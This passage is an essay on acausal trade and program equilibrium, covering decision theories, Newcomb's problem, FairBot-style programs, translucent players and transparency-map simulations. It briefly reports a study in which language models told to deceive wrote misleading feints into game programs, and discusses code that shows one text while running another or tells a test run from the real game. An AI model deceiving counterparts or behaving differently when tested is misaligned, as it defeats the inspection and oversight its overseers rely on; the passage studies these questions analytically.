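Drescher also drops the requirement that the two players help each other. An agent's decision to help one party may be correlated with a different party's decision to help the agent, which is closer to the position of one civilisation among many. But he says his argument assumes that the participants are perfectly rational and know this about one another, and that he knows of no entirely satisfactory treatment of people with more limited rationality.

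The civilisations also face different problems, since one has songs to preserve and the other has oceans to leave alone. Hofstadter's players were in identical positions, which made "the same answer" easy to define. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational reasoning to games that are not symmetric. In those games too, the players' decisions depend on each other only because both apply the same logic to the same assumptions, and agents in separate parts of the universe would have to arrive at those assumptions independently.

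### Which correlations count

Evidential and functional reasoners both cooperate with a copy, but for different reasons, and the difference matters when the counterpart is only partly similar. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, almost always, cancer. An evidential reasoner refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes because the lesion does not depend on any computation of her decision, and a different output from her decision function would not remove it.

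Suppose that civilisations on rich planets tend to be generous, and that rich planets are either common everywhere in the universe or rare everywhere. A civilisation's generosity would then be some evidence that distant civilisations are generous too. An evidential reasoner might count this correlation towards responsiveness, but a functional reasoner would count only the part that comes from both civilisations computing the same thing.

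*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) points out that in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with no twin, evidential decision theory can't recommend anything without explicit probabilities for the common causes that might link the players. An agent's self-knowledge may also weaken the evidence its choice gives about the other player. Philosophers have proposed versions of evidential decision theory on which an agent that already knows its own inclinations learns nothing further from its act, and these versions recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that knows it is generous might learn little about others by preserving the songs.

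Functional decision theory does not settle how much two agents' decisions depend on each other when the agents are only partly alike. Yudkowsky and Soares define dependence in terms of two systems that compute the same function, and they accept that errors weaken it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) handles similar functions by assuming that the players' decisions are 80% correlated, so that an agent who cooperates expects cooperation with probability 0.8. If an agent who defects likewise expects defection with probability 0.8, responsiveness is 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2), and cooperation is worthwhile at the standard payoffs. The paper's case for cooperation requires this correlation to be real, and there is no agreed method of calculating it for two kinds of mind that developed separately.

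### The causal theorist's objection

Lewis accepted that two prisoners might be almost certain to choose alike, but he still thought it rational to defect, or "rat", because a prisoner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted." Applied to the civilisations, the objection is that the first is better off by 1 if it does not preserve the songs, whether or not the second spares its oceans. The first can learn something about the second from the correlation, but cannot use it to influence what the second does.

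Lewis's paper connects the Prisoner's Dilemma to Newcomb's Problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take an open box containing $1,000. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses. Causal reasoners take both boxes, and they usually find the closed one empty because she predicted that they would. Lewis observed that the other prisoner can serve as the predictor, since another person in the same predicament is a replica of oneself, though perhaps a poor one.

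A common reply is that people who take one box, or who cooperate with their twins, end up richer. Causal theorists answer that such situations reward irrationality, so ending up richer doesn't show that a choice was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could reward any silly rule, such as picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They think Newcomb's Problem is different because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't show that an agent should count benefits it can't cause, which is the point in dispute.

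*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that a designer should not make an agent a causal reasoner if the agent will play against a perfect copy of itself. A causal theorist can agree, because the designer's choice causes what both copies do. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal reasoner would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor made the prediction.

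These arguments apply easily to the program game, because submitting a program is a commitment that the other side will read. They apply less well to the civilisations. If the first binds itself by law to preserve its songs, the law affects only its own archives, which the second will never consult. Unless someone built both civilisations, nobody is in the designer's position, and a causal reasoner has no more reason to make the commitment than to keep it.

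In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie challenges Lewis more directly. He imagines a symmetrical, deterministic universe in which he has a perfect mirror-image double. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. Leslie admits he doesn't cause the second throw, but says he can ensure it by throwing his own stone, which he calls "quasi-causing" it. He thinks quasi-causing is as good as causing for anyone who wants the second bird dead.

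Leslie then replaces the double with an actor who tries to copy his moves and occasionally makes a mistake. His choice now causally influences the actor's, yet one can still list the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma and see that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the actor does. Nobody should defect for that reason, because the actor's move depends on one's own. Leslie concludes that Lewis's argument wrongly treats connected choices as unconnected.

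The example shows that the payoff table alone cannot justify defecting. A causal theorist can accept that and say that the actor is connected in the way that matters, while the double is not. The remaining dispute is whether an agent should care about being able to ensure an outcome that it does not bring about, and more examples like this seem unlikely to settle it.

Leslie also extends the argument to imperfect replicas. He would cooperate with one that erred 8%, 35% or even 49% of the time, because his payoffs are a million minutes of freedom against a thousand. At the standard payoffs, an error rate of 8% is well below the limit for cooperation, but a rate of 35% gives a responsiveness of 0.3, which is too low.

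Treutlein notes that some self-described causal decision theorists also cooperate with copies of themselves, and he adopts an equilibrium concept for players who treat their choices as correlated. On Lewis's view, though, acausal trade between fully isolated agents fails no matter how similar they are.

An agent unsure which view is right might average them. If it gives the evidential view probability *w*, and responsiveness on that view is *s*, cooperation is worthwhile when *ws* exceeds 1/3. When *w* is 0.5, cooperation is worthwhile with an exact copy, but not with a counterpart whose responsiveness is 0.6. Averaging assumes that a gain of 3 counts the same under both views, which is open to dispute.

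### When one side can check

Some cases described as acausal trade have a causal link in one direction. Joshua Fox, the main author of LessWrong's entry on the subject, mentions an agent that lives in the other's future. Suppose that the second civilisation will dig up the ruins of the first, and will spare its oceans only if it finds the songs. The first then has an ordinary causal reason to preserve them, because the second will learn from the archive what the first did. If the first thinks there is a 0.4 probability that such a successor will exist, check and reciprocate, responsiveness is 0.4 and preserving the songs is worthwhile.

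The difficulty now lies with the second civilisation. It already has the songs and would keep them even if it wrecked the oceans. It has seen the first civilisation cooperate, so it gives that cooperation a probability of 1 whatever it does next. *p* and *q* are therefore equal on both the evidential and the causal reading.

Drescher considers a parallel case, Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts a million in the larger box only if her simulation shows that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the thousand in the smaller box. Drescher would leave the thousand even though he could see the million, because an agent disposed to take both would not have found the million there. He concedes that this conclusion is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk. If he is right, the second civilisation should spare its oceans. Otherwise the first needs another reason to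 expect this, such as the second's gratitude or its interest in impressing its own successors.

When neither side can observe the other, each has to predict what the other will do. Fox does not require the traders to resemble each other, but an agent that predicts another accurately has to represent how the other decides. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the predicted agent as having a "twin" inside the predictor's mind.

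A trader could back out at the last moment, but Fox argues that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted that too. This reply works if the partner predicts as well as Fox supposes and acts on its predictions. Suppose that the second civilisation predicts the first's choice correctly with probability *a*, that with probability *k* it does whatever it predicts the first will do, and that otherwise it ignores the prediction. Its responsiveness is then *k*(2*a* − 1). If its predictions are right 90% of the time and it acts on them 40% of the time, its responsiveness is 0.32, just short of what is needed.

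When two civilisations each act on a prediction of the other, each prediction contains the other, which creates a regress. Newcomb's problem avoids this. Drescher notes that the predictor's simulation must not have to simulate itself, and the closed box helps by hiding the result from the agent. The two civilisations have no such box. Programs that simulate each other end the regress by sometimes cooperating without running a simulation, with a small probability each time, and FairBots avoid it through Löb's theorem, but both methods start from the opponent's actual code.

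## Whether the inspected code governs what the agent does

Rose can use proofs and simulations to learn what a piece of code will do, but she can use them to predict Bill's move only if it comes from that code. The computer's guarantee that it does is important because Bill could otherwise change his mind and make a different move.

### Who does the choosing

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, deliberately replaced the players with programs and dropped the assumption that anyone was rational, because he thought the argument from likeness led into difficult questions about free will and backwards causation. In his imaginary tournament, every program plays every other program once. The opponents wear masks, so no program can recognise an individual, but each receives its opponent's code.

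Suppose five copies of MIRROR, the copy-matching program, and five programs that always defect enter the tournament. Each MIRROR cooperates with the other four. At the standard payoffs, each MIRROR finishes with 8 and each defector with 0. Just before the paper was printed, Howard learned that McAfee had already obtained the result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*.

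No program in this tournament makes the kind of choice that divides decision theorists. Once MIRROR has found that the texts match, defecting would give it 3 instead of 2, but its code has no step that weighs this. The people who write the programs make the choices, and they finish before the first game starts. In Critch and colleagues' definitions, the designers play a higher-level game in which each picks an agent, and the agents then play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proofs of program equilibrium are about the higher-level game, so they do not show that a player who is free to choose at the last moment would cooperate.

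Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe the same arrangement without computers. A player can commit herself by handing her decision to an agent with an instruction she cannot take back, and the agent's behaviour can depend on whom the other player has hired. In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side can be cooperative or aggressive. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each may also appear in person. If Rose and Bill are the couple, Rose gets these amounts at the standard payoffs:

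| Rose's choice | Bill hires a flexible lawyer | Bill hires a tough lawyer | Bill cooperates in person | Bill is aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tough lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperates in person | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Aggressive in person | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Rose never does worse by hiring the flexible lawyer, so both hiring one is an equilibrium, in which each gets 2. This depends on the lawyers behaving as their type requires, and on Rose being unable to dismiss hers once she sees that Bill's is about to cooperate.

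The row in which Rose cooperates in person matters for agents who cannot show their code, such as an isolated civilisation, because they always play in person. Kalai and colleagues call commitments voluntary only if each player may also play the game directly and in private, so that the other side's device cannot react to what that player intends. A flexible lawyer therefore treats a Rose who plays in person the same way whether she intends to cooperate or to be aggressive. Since he will be aggressive either way, she does better to be aggressive too.

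With a richer set of devices, Kalai and colleagues prove that two players can reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs in equilibrium, including those they can reach only by coordinating their randomising. They describe the devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. Even their everyday examples need someone outside the game to enforce the commitments. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements, so the newspaper or some legal body has to reject advertisements that do not determine a price.

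### Code that can be swapped

If no outsider enforces the commitment, a player who displays a cooperative plan has only displayed an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why either player should expect the other to carry out a visible intention "if there is benefit in ignoring it". In the notation that Critch and colleagues use, the gap is easy to see. An agent there has two parts, a function that picks the action and a string of text that the opponent reads. If the text did not have to be a copy of the function, Rose could submit this:

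```
def Rose(other_source):
    return D
Rose.source = (the text of the copy-matching program)
```

This earns her 3 against Bill's copy-matching program. With a suitable text on display, it would also beat FairBot and the simulating program, because they would examine a program other than the one that is playing.

Howard knew of the same weakness in biology. Evolutionary biologists have considered a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them altruistic towards anyone with the label. A mutant with the beard but not the altruism would exploit the rest. Howard's programs avoid this problem because they check the code that determines the other program's behavior. If the displayed text can differ from the running program, however, a program can display the cooperative text and still defect, as the mutant does.

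Inspection can still work if Bill is likely enough to discover the swap. Suppose his program has probability *d* of discovering it before acting, and defects if it does. An honest Rose gets 2. A Rose who displays cooperative code and defects gets 3 if the trick succeeds and 0 if it fails, an average of 3(1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good when 3(1 − *d*) ≤ 2, so *d* has to be at least 1/3.

Bill can swap his code too, and Rose's program then has the same chance of discovering the swap. The table gives her average payoff in each case.

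| Chance of discovery | Both honest | Only Rose swaps | Only Bill swaps | Both swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *d* is below 1/3, Rose and Bill each do better by swapping, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that they both be honest. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, now over whether to show one's real code. When *d* is between 1/3 and 1, each does best by making the same choice as the other. Good inspection therefore makes an honest equilibrium possible, but both swapping is also an equilibrium.

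False alarms raise the threshold. If Bill's check wrongly flags honest code with probability *f*, an honest Rose gets −1 whenever that happens, because her program cooperates while his defects. Her average falls to 2 − 3*f*, and honesty is at least as good for her as swapping only if *d* − *f* is at least 1/3. This difference measures how responsive Bill's program is to her honesty. A check that catches 60% of swaps and flags 30% of honest programs falls just short, with a difference of 0.3.

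Bill also has to discover the swap before his program cooperates. After that, there is no second round in which to punish her, so only a penalty from outside the game can deter her. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be at least 10. Courts can impose penalties on companies, but the two civilisations have nobody who could do so.

### True code that still misleads

Rose may show Bill the code she is really running and still surprise him. The simplest way is to edit it between the inspection and the game. Her program may also depend on something Bill does not see. For instance, a program that can consult a clock might be able to tell a simulated run from the real game, and if it can, the simulated run is not a fair sample of Rose's play.

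Howard defines a program to include any data it stores. A program that remembers an earlier game is therefore a different program from one that doesn't, and someone who reads only the instructions sees only part of what will act. Hardware matters for a similar reason. Howard also imagines a tournament with a time limit, where some programs run on faster computers than others. A program might cooperate if it works out that its opponent will cooperate, and defect if time runs out. The same code could then cooperate on a fast computer and defect on a slow one.

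*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on a milder problem, code that is genuine but written to mislead. Language models wrote Python programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins. Each match had ten rounds of programming, and before writing a new program, a model could read its opponent's program from the previous round. Some models had instructions to deceive where it helped, including by the way they presented their code. Only these models wrote feints into their programs, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

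That result is little evidence about swapping, because the computer always ran the code that the other side read. It also comes from a single model, Kimi-K2, playing against versions of itself with different instructions. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave various models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time. So a reader may sometimes mispredict what code will do, even when it is the code that runs.

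### Players who may give themselves away

Rose's swap is one case of a more general situation, in which a player who seems set to cooperate considers doing something else and may give herself away. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) develops a theory of such situations. Ordinary game theory treats players as opaque, meaning that if one switches strategy, the others carry on as before. Translucent players believe that the others might notice a switch.

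Halpern and Pass give an example in which two firms can each cooperate with the other or sue it. A firm gains *r* by suing and loses a larger amount *p* if it is sued. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and a decision to sue leaks to the other firm with probability ε. A firm that learns of a coming lawsuit will sue as well. Switching from cooperating to suing would therefore gain a firm *r* but add an expected loss of *p*ε, so the firm keeps cooperating if *p*ε > *r*. With *r* = 1 and *p* = 3, the game is the standard one with 2 subtracted from every payoff, and ε has to exceed 1/3. This threshold matches the one for swapped code because a leak has the same effect as a successful inspection. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both gain from spying on each other.

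In the general theory, for each strategy she might switch to, a player has a belief about what the others would do if she switched. Her intended strategy is rational if she expects it to do at least as well as any alternative would, given how she thinks the others would react to the switch. Ordinary rationality is the special case in which she thinks they would not react. The theory does not require the players to know each other's programs, so it applies to cases that the program game does not cover.

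The theory also rules out very little. Halpern and Pass ask which strategies remain possible when everyone is rational, each player believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategy, and so on without end. Such players discard a strategy only if its best possible payoff is worse than the worst possible payoff of some alternative, then repeat the test with the strategies that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survives because it can yield as much as 2, while defection can yield as little as 0. Defection also survives because it can yield 3, while cooperation can yield −1. The choice between them depends on what the players believe about leaks, which the theory does not specify.

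Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, also allow for doubt about whether the other player would have cooperated in the first place. Rose intends to cooperate. She thinks that Bill would notice a change of plan with probability α, and that if he noticed nothing he would cooperate with probability β. Cooperating gets her 3β − 1 on average, and defecting gets her 3(1 − α)β, because Bill will defect if he notices. Cooperating is therefore better when αβ > 1/3. If she thinks there is an even chance that he would notice, cooperating is better only if she also thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate when he notices nothing.

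Critch and colleagues object that translucency results assume players know each other to be rational, even in situations that do not arise, which is unrealistic for present-day software and institutions. This objection is fair for the theorem on discarded strategies, but it does not apply to the condition αβ > 1/3, which concerns one player's beliefs and assumes nothing about whether the others are rational.

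Those beliefs do not have to be true, however. Capraro and Halpern stress that their results depend only on what Rose thinks Bill would do. They use the model to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where the players sit at computers and cannot detect each other's intentions. They suggest that people carry over from daily life a habit of expecting others to see through them, and cite research in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They also cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 63% of people defected when they did not know the other player's choice and 90% did when they knew it, since a person who already knows the other's move has no reason to worry about revealing their own intentions.

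This is plausible as psychology, though Capraro and Halpern say that researchers still need to test whether people believe they are translucent and find out how large α is. It does not justify cooperating in the laboratory, where Capraro and Halpern concede that the belief is arguably out of place.

### An agent whose code nobody reads

Nothing leaks from one civilisation to the other, so a causal reasoner in the first should set α at 0, and the condition αβ > 1/3 fails whatever β is. Halpern and Pass's formalism does not require a physical leak, though. They say that the theory perhaps closest to theirs is the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's, in which players may hold a different expectation about the opponent for each of their own possible acts. Capraro and Halpern suggest that their model could also formalise "quasi-magical thinking", in which people reason as if their own thoughts influenced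 other people's while knowing that they do not. An evidential reasoner relies on a correlation instead.

The second civilisation sees no code, so it has to reason about a model of a kind of civilisation that it thinks might exist. Suppose that the model preserves its songs and the second civilisation spares its oceans as a result. The first then gets 2 by preserving the songs and 3 by letting them decay, unless the model would then have let its songs decay too. The model has to govern the choice in roughly the way that submitted code governs a move, and a few things might bring this about.

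If the model reproduces the first civilisation in every detail, it also reproduces any late decision to abandon the songs. It therefore reveals a change of plan as surely as a perfect inspection would, with *d* = 1. But by Howard's rule, such a model would have to include everything that the first civilisation remembers, and it would need the same inputs. A copy that was perfect a century ago may have diverged since, if the original has learned something that the copy has not. To build the model deliberately, the second civilisation would need the very information that it cannot get because the two are isolated.

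Another suggestion is that the model and the first civilisation need only share their way of deciding this question. Howard proposed a version of this in reply to the objection that two players with identical programs are really one individual and so face no dilemma. His programs check which subroutine, or self-contained block of code, the opponent uses in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if it is the same as their own. The programs can differ in everything else, and can even remember earlier games, provided that the subroutine never consults those memories. Nakayama later generalised Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as copies of itself.

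Howard's programs have the opponent's whole code, so they can see that the opponent will use the subroutine they have found. A civilisation reasoning about a model has no such assurance. Suppose a council in the first civilisation decides by the procedure in the model and votes to preserve the songs, but the treasury refuses to pay. The model was right about the council, but the songs still decay. The effect is the same as that of Rose's trick, even if nobody meant to deceive, and there is no chance of discovering it. Functional decision theory rules out this problem by assumption, since it starts from an agent whose acts are the outputs of her decision function.

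To close the gap, the model would have to cover the treasury and anything else that could overturn the vote. That would make it more like an exact copy, though it does not have to be exact. If the model would reproduce such a reversal with probability *d*, and never includes a reversal that does not happen, the earlier calculation applies and an evidential reasoner should preserve the songs when *d* is at least 1/3.

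The first civilisation could instead try to make its decision irreversible in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea that transparent agents may do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than by acting on whatever they intend when the time comes. For example, if the founders endow an archive that no later government can close, the treasury cannot reverse their decision.

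The policy ties the later act to the founders' decision, but the second civilisation's model still has to be tied to that decision. Either the model copies the founders exactly or they share its procedure, so the earlier questions apply to the founders' choice too. The policy helps somewhat, because one founding decision is probably easier to model than centuries of politics. A counterpart that rewards only commitments it can inspect will, like the flexible lawyer, ignore the policy.

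The policy also has to last. If each generation keeps the archive open with probability 0.95, the chance that it is still open after twenty generations is about 0.36. If the favour depends on the archive staying open that long, the second civilisation would give up 1 to spare its oceans and gain about 1.08 on average, so the bargain would barely be worth making even if it had a perfect model of the founders.

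## Partial knowledge of one opponent's program

Suppose the program Rose submits does choose her action, but Bill's program cannot read all of it. A copy-matching program then cannot compare the full text with its own, and FairBot lacks the exact code it needs for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues built a model of this situation in which knowledge of the opponent's program ranges from complete to none. Two other models each replace the opponent's text with a single number.

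### Turning a program into a belief

In the model, both players choose from a finite list of programs that they both know. Each program receives a belief, meaning a probability for each program on the list, instead of its opponent's text, and chooses its action based on that belief. For each player, a rule called a *transparency map* determines what belief that player's program receives about the program the other player submitted. Neither player can alter either map.

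The table uses a list of three programs: a version of FairBot, a program that always cooperates and a program that always defects. It shows what Bill's program might receive about Rose's under three different maps.

| Rose submits | Exact map | Blurred map | Constant map |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot, 100% | FairBot, 60%; always defects, 40% | One third each |
| Always defects | Always defects, 100% | FairBot, 60%; always defects, 40% | One third each |
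| Always cooperates | Always cooperates, 100% | Always cooperates, 100% | One third each |

If both maps are exact, each program receives the identity of the program it faces, and the model is the program game again. If both maps are constant, Bill's program receives the same belief, and so acts the same way, whatever Rose submits. Her choice of program then affects the outcome only through her own action, and the model is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

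Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every map. What varies from map to map is whether cooperation is an equilibrium too.

### Deviations that the other side cannot detect

Under the blurred map, Rose can replace FairBot with the program that always defects without changing the belief that Bill's program receives. If Bill's program was going to cooperate, it still will, and Rose gets 3 instead of 2. Duclaux and colleagues turn this kind of replacement into a general condition.

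**Undetectable deviations.** Rose has undetectable deviations if, for every program π she might submit, every belief μ that her program might receive and every action *x*, the list contains a program ρ such that

1. Bill's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
2. ρ plays *x* when it receives μ.

The condition for Bill is the same with the names exchanged. The blurred map narrowly fails to meet it, because Rose cannot replace the always-cooperating program with another that looks the same to Bill.

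**Theorem.** If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that Rose's program π and Bill's program form a pure equilibrium in which Rose plays *a* and Bill plays *b*.

1. Let μ be the belief that Rose's program receives about Bill's, and let *x* be the action that would serve her best against *b*.
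2. By the condition, some program ρ looks the same to Bill as π does and plays *x* on receiving μ.
3. If Rose submits ρ, Bill's program receives the same belief as before and so still plays *b*. Rose now gets the best payoff available against *b*.
4. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, she cannot have gained by this. So *a* was already a best reply to *b*.
5. The same argument applied to Bill shows that *b* was a best reply to *a*. The two actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

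For the second half, take any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game and let each player submit a program that ignores its belief and plays the equilibrium action. Neither player can change what the other's program does or find a better reply to it, so the two programs are an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so the players no longer cooperate in equilibrium. This holds even if only one player, say Rose, has undetectable deviations. The first half of the proof, applied to Rose alone, shows that she defects in every pure equilibrium. Bill would then get −1 by cooperating, which he can avoid by submitting the program that always defects, so he defects too.

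The theorem applies to more than constant maps. Suppose Bill's program receives only the length of Rose's program. Programs of different lengths will produce different beliefs. But if the list contains a defecting program and a cooperating program of every length, Rose can always defect without changing the information Bill's program receives. Bill needs information that changes whenever her program's behavior changes.

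Testing has the same weakness. If Bill's program learns only how Rose's program behaves on a set of test inputs, she can submit a program that passes every test and defects on some other input. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter her only if her program cannot tell the real game from a test. The simulating program met this requirement by running its opponent on the exact input it would face in the game.

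### An agent with only a prior

The second civilisation may form a detailed belief about the first by working out from physics, biology and its own history which kinds of mind are likely to arise, and how many of them would preserve their songs. But that belief stays the same whether or not the first civilisation preserves its songs, and the first civilisation's belief about the second is likewise unaffected by what the second does. Both civilisations therefore have undetectable deviations, and in the only equilibrium the songs decay and the oceans are spoiled.

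A more accurate belief would not help. Suppose the second civilisation is certain, and correct, that the first works like FairBot. It would hold the same belief if the first worked like the program that always defects, so the first still gains 1 by defecting. For the theorem, a belief counts as knowledge of the opponent only if it would have been different for a different opponent.

The one-sided version applies when one civilisation digs up the other's ruins. The successor can see whether the songs survived, but its predecessor could never see the oceans. The successor can therefore deviate without being detected, so both sides defect in equilibrium. The earlier argument about responsiveness led to the same conclusion by different reasoning.

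This is a strong negative result, and it holds under three assumptions that an isolated agent might question.

The first is the finite list of programs that both players know. Whether undetectable deviations exist depends on what is on the list. In a game with two actions, they require at least two programs for each belief the other player might form, so that Rose can either cooperate or defect without changing that belief. A list of eight programs can therefore allow them only if it produces at most four different beliefs. A short list can make cooperation look safe because it leaves out the program that a cheat would write. Two civilisations have no agreed list, and any realistic one would be enormous.

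The theorem also covers only pure equilibria, in which each player submits one program for certain. If Bill chooses at random among several programs, Rose's program may receive any of several beliefs. The condition guarantees a suitable replacement for each belief, but not a single replacement that defects on all of them, so the proof does not carry over. With constant maps, Bill's randomizing makes no difference, because Rose's program can receive only one belief and defection is better against every mixture.

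The assumption that matters most for acausal trade is that players deviate alone. Step 3 holds Bill's program fixed while Rose changes hers, as any argument about Nash equilibrium does. An evidential reasoner would object that if Rose defects, a counterpart who reasons as she does has probably defected too. The theorem leaves this objection open, because it shows only that a prior gives players no reason to cooperate if they treat the other side's choice as settled. Any case for cooperation between isolated agents therefore has to come from the correlation between their choices.

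### A cautious FairBot

FairBot needs a new rule when it receives a belief instead of a text. Duclaux and colleagues have it consider each candidate in turn and add up the probabilities of those it would be willing to cooperate with:

```
total = 0
for each program P that the belief gives some probability:
    search for a proof that P cooperates if P is certain it faces this program
    if there is such a proof: add P's probability to total
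if total is at least the caution level: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The programmer sets the caution level between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the program cooperates when at least half of its belief lies on programs that have passed the test. At 1, it cooperates only when all of its belief lies on such programs. With an exact map, there is only one candidate, and the program behaves like the original FairBot.

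With a less helpful map, it loses FairBot's protection against defectors. Suppose Bill submits this program with a caution level of 0.5 and receives beliefs through the blurred map from the first table. FairBot passes his program's test, so the total is 0.6 whether Rose has submitted FairBot or the program that always defects. His program cooperates in both cases, and he gets −1 if Rose has submitted the program that always defects. The proofs his program found were correct, but in that case they were about a program Rose had not submitted.

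Raising the caution level to 0.7 would protect Bill, but then his program would also defect against a real FairBot, because at any caution level it treats two opponents the same way if they produce the same belief.

A second weakness lies in the condition "if P is certain it faces this program". Suppose Bill's map is exact, so he knows Rose's program perfectly, and her program cooperates only when it is certain that it faces his. Bill's program proves that hers would cooperate given certainty, so it cooperates. But if Rose's map is blurred and her program receives only an 80% belief that it faces his, it defects. Bill loses 1 despite knowing Rose's code, because his program doesn't account for her program's uncertainty about his.

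### How much transparency the programs need

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much transparency their programs need before they cooperate. They used the standard payoffs and a library of eight programs. Besides FairBot and the two programs that ignore their opponent, the library has the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, and four programs that run the opponent against some other program and react to the result:

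- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against the program that always cooperates, and copies what it does.
- DBot runs the opponent against the program that always defects, and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both of those programs.
- EBot defects against anything that cooperates with the always-defecting program. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with the always-cooperating program or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

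The transparency maps use a distance between programs, so a belief puts most of its probability on programs close to the one submitted. A candidate program at distance *d* from the submitted one gets probability proportional to e^(−*d*/*T*). As *T* shrinks towards 0, the map becomes exact. As *T* grows, the belief depends less and less on which program was submitted, and the map approaches a constant.

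They measured the distance between two programs in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents in the library against which the two programs act differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other, relative to the size of the larger.

To compare the two, Duclaux and colleagues defined a transparency level, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so at a level of 0.14 the signal removes about 0.42 bits. For each level from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they worked out every equilibrium of the library and simulated populations with random starting mixtures, in which programs that earned more than the average became more common.

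With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. FairBot survived in every run, usually alongside TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates. FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium of this library.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. For example, at a caution level of 0.8 with the behavioural distance, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency that allowed full cooperation.

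| Caution level | Behavioural distance | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first threshold is easy to reconstruct from the definitions. At a transparency of 0.14 with the behavioural distance, Bill's FairBot receives roughly these beliefs:

| Candidate | Would FairBot cooperate with it? | Belief if Rose submits FairBot | Belief if Rose always defects |
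|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Yes | 31% | 12% |
| TitForTatBot | Yes | 14% | 6% |
| Always cooperates | Yes | 5% | 2% |
| Cooperates unless it proves defection | No | 14% | 6% |
| OBot | No | 14% | 26% |
| Always defects | No | 10% | 39% |
| EBot | No | 7% | 6% |
| DBot | No | 5% | 4% |

If Rose submits FairBot, the candidates Bill's program would cooperate with add up to 50%, which is just enough for his program to cooperate at a caution level of 0.5. If she submits the program that always defects, they add up to 20%, and his program defects. With any less transparency, two FairBots would not recognise each other and would both defect.

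Duclaux and colleagues found that simulated populations below the thresholds converged to mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of transparency, all with the behavioural distance: 0.03 with caution 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 with caution 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 with caution 0.9. In these ranges there are equilibria in which both players cooperate one time in six or one time in three. The populations there cycled among FairBot, EBot, TitForTatBot and the program that cooperates unless it proves defection, without ever settling, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time in the long run.

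### An unsettled question about proofs

The thresholds also depend on a convention about what FairBot can prove. When FairBot meets DBot, DBot runs FairBot against the always-defecting program. FairBot defects, so DBot does the opposite and cooperates. FairBot would cooperate in return if it could prove that DBot cooperates. But the proof has to show that FairBot defects against the always-defecting program, and FairBot does so only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. FairBot must therefore prove, within its length limit, that a search with the same limit finds no proof.

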